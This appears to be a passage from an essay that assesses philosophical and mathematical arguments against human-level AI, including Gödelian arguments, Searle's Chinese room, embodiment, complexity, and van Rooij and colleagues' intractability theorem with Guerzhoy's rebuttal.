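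The philosopher C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas with a sentence like "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it. If he doesn't assert it, the sentence is true, and everyone else can assert it without contradiction, but nobody would conclude from this that everyone else has a kind of mind that Lucas lacks.

Computer scientists have since proved a related result about AI. On their definitions, if a system never makes mistakes and people may assume this, then people can easily and provably solve some problems that the system can't. Here too, people have the advantage because they are allowed to make that assumption.

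Penrose answers the first test by claiming that brains use physical processes that no computer can reproduce. As Guerzhoy explains, Penrose thinks cognition may be computation in some sense, but not the kind a Turing machine can perform. He looks for these processes in a future theory of quantum gravity. No established theory implies that brains can do this, so his argument depends on new physics as well as on mathematicians being consistent. Even if he is right, engineers might be able to build a machine that used the same physics.

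The limit would also have little effect on performance. It applies to a system that never proves anything false, but a program can make mistakes and correct them, as mathematicians do. Turing said in 1947 that if we expect a machine to be infallible, it can't also be intelligent.

Gödel's and Turing's results make mathematics hard for computers. According to *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024), finding proofs in most standard mathematical theories is as hard as the definition of the problem allows. A program can check all possible proofs in order of length and will eventually find a proof of a given statement if one exists. But no method can detect every case where no proof exists, so the program may search forever. Human mathematicians have the same limitation unless Lucas and Penrose are right.

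### Why a simulated storm gets nobody wet

The philosopher John Searle argued that even a computer that performed as well as a person might understand nothing. In his Chinese room, published in 1980, a man who knows no Chinese sits with a rule book written in English. People pass in questions in Chinese. He follows the rules, copies out other characters and passes them back, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He still doesn't understand a word. Searle's argument has three premises:

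1. A program only specifies how to manipulate symbols according to their form.
2. Minds have thoughts that mean something.
3. Manipulating symbols by their form is not enough to produce meaning.

Searle concludes that running a program is never enough to produce a mind. His third premise resembles the symbol grounding problem, but he doesn't think adding sensors would solve it. He replied that if someone connected the room to a robot's cameras, the man inside would just receive more symbols he didn't understand.

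Many critics answer that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole room could understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rule book and work outdoors, so that he contained the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand. But our intuitions about this may be unreliable, because few people can picture the process well enough to be sure what it would or wouldn't understand. A language model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 200 billion additions and multiplications per token, so at one operation a second, the man would need over 6,000 years to produce a single token.

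Searle also compared AI with other simulations, pointing out that a computer model of a storm gets nobody wet. A storm has to contain moving air and water, and the model contains neither. But a computer that simulates addition really adds, because adding just means getting from the right inputs to the right output. The comparison can't settle whether understanding is more like a storm or more like addition, which is the point in dispute.

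The argument passes the first test, because Searle thought brains are machines that cause understanding. He allowed that a different machine with the same causal powers could understand too. He didn't explain which powers those are, or how brain cells produce meaning when no single cell understands anything.

On the second test, Searle's argument sets no limit on performance, because he stipulated that the room answers perfectly. If he is right, a computer could translate contracts and diagnose illnesses as well as anyone without understanding either. The lack of understanding would matter a great deal if we wanted to know whether the computer had a mind.

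### Thinking with the whole body

Herrmann-Pillath's fourth and most fundamental reason for a limit on AI is that people think with their whole bodies. He objects to the idea that the brain is a computer that receives data from outside. He points out that the nervous system reaches a guitarist's fingertips, and that hormones and other fluids constantly change how it works. In his view, neuroscience, especially its more radical work on embodied cognition, has refuted this idea.

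Bodies influence thought. Hunger, for example, can make it hard to concentrate. But this doesn't show that computers can't do what the body does for thinking. A hormone might make thousands of brain cells respond more strongly for an hour, and a program can represent this by multiplying the outputs of the corresponding units by 1.2 for the same period. Real hormones have much more complicated effects, but to prove that these rule out every digital computer, a critic would have to show that no program could capture the effects that matter.

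People can also lose much of the connection between brain and body and still think. Someone paralysed from the neck down can play chess by calling out her moves. This is only partial evidence, because she still has hormones and a lifetime of bodily experience. Still, it suggests that the brain's connection with the fingertips, though important for playing the guitar, isn't necessary for intelligence in general.

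Herrmann-Pillath allows that AI might achieve forms of intelligence beyond the human kind, and that radically different approaches might succeed where language models fail. So he rules out human intelligence in a system with the wrong kind of body, which is closer to ruling out an exact reproduction of human intelligence than to ruling out good performance. It is unclear how similar the body would have to be. Comments under his essay include the speculation that a machine might need the full range of body chemistry, and possibly even the microbes that live in and on us, and the question of what kind of body an AI would have if it ran a power grid fitted with sensors.

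In *What's Stopping Us Achieving Artificial General Intelligence?*, Efimov, Dubrovsky and Matveev also hold that general intelligence requires physical contact with the world, but conclude that a robot could have such intelligence. They classify a machine's activities as verbal or non-verbal, and as virtual or physical. A chatbot's activities are verbal and virtual, while folding laundry is non-verbal and physical. A machine would have general intelligence if it could act in all four combinations and carry what it learned from one to another. However, they define AGI as an ability of robots, so part of their conclusion is true by definition.

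We need to be careful with evidence from people who have lost senses. In the Soviet Union, four deaf-blind students from a school in Zagorsk graduated from Moscow State University, and officials presented this as proof that teaching could build a mind from nothing. But the students had lost their sight and hearing after they learned to speak, not at birth as was claimed. Two could still hear a little, and the other two could see well enough to travel around the city alone. Their success therefore doesn't show that language can replace the senses, but it doesn't show that a machine would need a body either.

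### Systems that mathematics can't predict

If thinking involves the whole body, copying it would require a model of the whole body. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue, roughly, that engineers can build a machine with human intelligence only if they have an adequate mathematical model of the human mind and nervous system. That system is complex, meaning that its parts keep changing, affect one another differently in different contexts, and exchange energy with their surroundings. They hold that no mathematics can model such systems adequately, and conclude that nobody will ever build the machine.

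Weather forecasting shows that some complex systems really do resist prediction. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. After *t* days, an initial error e₀ has grown to

e(t) = e₀ × 2^(t/2).

If forecast errors double every two days, measurements ten times as accurate would make forecasts useful for only 6.6 days longer, because errors grow about tenfold in that time. No realistic improvement in instruments would let us predict whether it will rain on a particular afternoon next year. The brain may be harder to predict than the weather.

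But a machine doesn't need to predict a particular brain to match human abilities. A doctor can't predict what another doctor would write, word for word, and can still treat the patient. A weather model can produce a realistic storm without predicting when the next real one will arrive. Unpredictability is therefore a clearer obstacle to copying a person exactly than to matching their abilities.

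Engineers also don't always need a model of what they want to match. Nobody derived equations for conversation before training the first chatbots on examples of it. Landgrebe and Smith expect such training to fail because language and society keep changing, so a sample from the past doesn't represent the future. This is a problem for a model with frozen parameters, but people also learn only from the past, and they cope by continuing to learn. Landgrebe and Smith don't show that machines can't do the same.

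The claim that no mathematics could be adequate goes further than the evidence. Landgrebe and Smith have good reasons to think that present methods can't give a complete model of the nervous system. To rule out every future method, they would need a proof about all possible theories, and they would also have to show that an imperfect model isn't good enough. Brains came about without any mathematical model, so the lack of one can't rule out machines that designers train or evolve without fully understanding them.

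### All the uses of a screwdriver

Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman argue in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022) that no algorithm can be as inventive as a living thing. One of Kauffman's favourite examples is a screwdriver. People use it to turn screws, open tins of paint, wedge doors and scrape off putty, and nobody could list every use. New uses depend on what else is around and what someone is trying to do, so we can't work them all out from the screwdriver's shape and material. The three argue that an algorithm works only with the possibilities its designers have defined, so it can never find a truly new use, an ability that general intelligence requires.

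It is plausible that nobody can list every use in advance. But a robot doesn't need a list of uses to find a new one. Suppose its arm has seven joints with 100 possible positions each, and consider movements that consist of ten postures in a row. There are

(100⁷)¹⁰ = 10¹⁴⁰

such movements. The number is far too large to search one by one, but anything the arm can do with a screwdriver in ten postures is somewhere in that set, whether or not anyone has thought of it. If the robot tries pushing the screwdriver under a door and finds that the door stays open, it has found a new use. The designers defined the movements but not the uses.

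The robot would need good guesses about what to try and a way to notice that an open door was useful. It could get the guesses from a language model and the judgement from a reward. Six of the agents on the simulated island found that a cube flies higher when thrown in mid-jump, which the designers hadn't known. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman could object that the island's code already contained this rule. But the same is true of human discoveries, since the laws of physics already allowed screwdrivers to wedge doors before anyone tried it.

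Their deeper point is that new uses come from new goals, and that only organisms have goals of their own. This depends on the argument from self-production, and if that fails, the screwdriver example adds little. The argument has some difficulty with the first test, because people also have a limited number of muscles, senses and brain cells and still find new uses. Its supporters have to explain why people, who are physical systems too, can go beyond possibilities that someone could have defined beforehand, while computers cannot. On the second test, it rules out a complete list of uses, which no person has either.

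### A theorem about learning from human behaviour

Unlike most other critics, the cognitive scientists van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) offer a formal proof, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They argue that learning from data could not produce even a crude imitation of human behaviour in a realistic amount of time. They accept, however, that the mind may be a kind of computation, so a program with human abilities could exist.

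They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can collect as many examples as she has time for, each consisting of a situation *s* and something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors, and she can use any present or future learning method. She has to find a program *A*, no longer than a fixed length *K*, that does better than chance:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n).

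Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s contains those that a person might show in situation *s*, and *n* is the number of bits needed to describe a situation. If there are 100 possible behaviours and 20 of them are human-like, a random choice would be human-like 20% of the time. The margin ε(n) can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. With *n* = 100 and a margin of 1/*n*, the program would need to be right only 21% of the time. Dr. Ingenia's method may also fail on most attempts, as long as its probability of success also shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*.

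A method counts as tractable if the time it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. When *n* is 100, *n*³ is a million steps, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. To show that Dr. Ingenia has no tractable method, van Rooij and colleagues use a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone provides examples of questions with yes-or-no answers and promises that either some short, fast program gets every answer right, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to find out which is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable, given assumptions in computer science that most experts believe but nobody has proved.

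The proof then works by contradiction:

1. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia has a tractable learning method.
2. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle, and treat its questions as situations and its answers as behaviours.
3. Run the method several times on the examples, test the resulting programs on new examples, and keep the best one.
4. If this program clearly beats chance, a perfect program must exist. If it doesn't, the answers are almost certainly unpredictable to any short program.
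5. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance in a reasonable time, which is impossible. So Dr. Ingenia has no such method.

From this, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that seems human until someone tests it properly. They apply the result to abilities such as language and perception and to the whole mind, and argue that building the parts separately won't help, because combining them would be intractable. They mainly worry about psychologists who use AI systems as models of the mind. When van Rooij and Guest published a follow-up article on that danger in 2026, van Rooij told Radboud University that researchers can't treat AI as a cheat code.

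### Where the proof goes wrong

The main published objection is Guerzhoy's (2024) *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, which appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the proof. He points out that the second step replaces human behaviour with arbitrary puzzles. A method that learns how people behave could fail on those puzzles and still do everything Dr. Ingenia wants. The proof therefore shows that no tractable method can learn *every* pattern that a short, fast program could produce. Computer scientists already knew that, and it doesn't establish whether human behaviour is one of the hard patterns.

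To show that the proof must be flawed, Guerzhoy replaces "human behaviour" in it with "labels for photographs". The mathematics doesn't change, so the proof would also show that no computer can learn to classify the pictures in ImageNet, which neural networks have done successfully since 2012. It would even imply that learning which pictures are darker than a medium grey is intractable, though a few lines of code can do it.

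Human behaviour has a lot of structure that a learner can exploit. For example, chess players almost always make legal moves, and people writing English mostly use English words. A learner designed around the right kind of structure can succeed where a fully general one would fail. Image networks learn quickly partly because they are built on the assumption that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in the picture. Nobody knows whether any design suits human behaviour equally well, but the proof doesn't rule one out.

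Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that human behaviour has no such structure, because people can think about anything. With pen and paper, a person can in principle carry out any algorithm, including those that produce scrambled output no learner could predict, such as encrypting a message with a secret key. Guerzhoy answers that if the data include the written steps, the task may become much easier. If the data leave out the key, another person couldn't predict the message either. Repairing the proof would require finding behaviour that people can produce, that no machine can learn, and that matters for human intelligence.

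Existing systems also seem to meet the low standard that the theorem sets. If ten of a language model's 100,000 possible tokens would continue a sentence naturally, a random choice would be acceptable once in 10,000 attempts. Current models do far better than that, even with very long texts. Defenders of the theorem can reply that writing is only part of human behaviour and that performance must collapse as situations become more complex. But the theorem describes how the difficulty grows in the worst case. It contains no estimate of when problems become too hard for a real computer, so the claim about the next few decades doesn't follow from it.

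Van Rooij and colleagues also expect that anyone who finds an AI system very human-like hasn't tested it critically enough. Careful tests do often reveal differences, as the experiments on word ratings and free listing did. But if every success counts as a sign of weak testing, it is hard to see what could be evidence against applying the theorem to AI.

A further problem is that children learn to talk and behave like the people around them within a few years, from far less data than a language model uses. If it were intractable for any physical system to learn human-like behaviour from examples, children couldn't do it. The natural reply is that a child is born with a human brain, which already contains most of the solution, while Dr. Ingenia has to start from nothing. But then evolution must have produced the solution in the child's brain.

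Guerzhoy extends this into a more general argument. Suppose that no physical process can tractably produce creatures with human-level language. Since the Earth did produce them, either an exponentially unlikely event happened here, or the widely believed assumption behind such intractability results (that P ≠ NP) is false. He thinks doubting the assumption would be more reasonable. The theorem about Dr. Ingenia doesn't lead to this choice, because it is about learning from recordings of human behaviour, whereas evolution selected creatures that survived. But for the same reason, the theorem doesn't cover an AI system that learns by acting and receiving rewards.

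Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that machines can learn to behave like people. Human behaviour may still be too hard to learn from any realistic amount of data. To prove that it is, someone would first have to describe human behaviour in precise mathematical terms, and then show that no learner, however well its design suited that behaviour, could learn it in a reasonable time.
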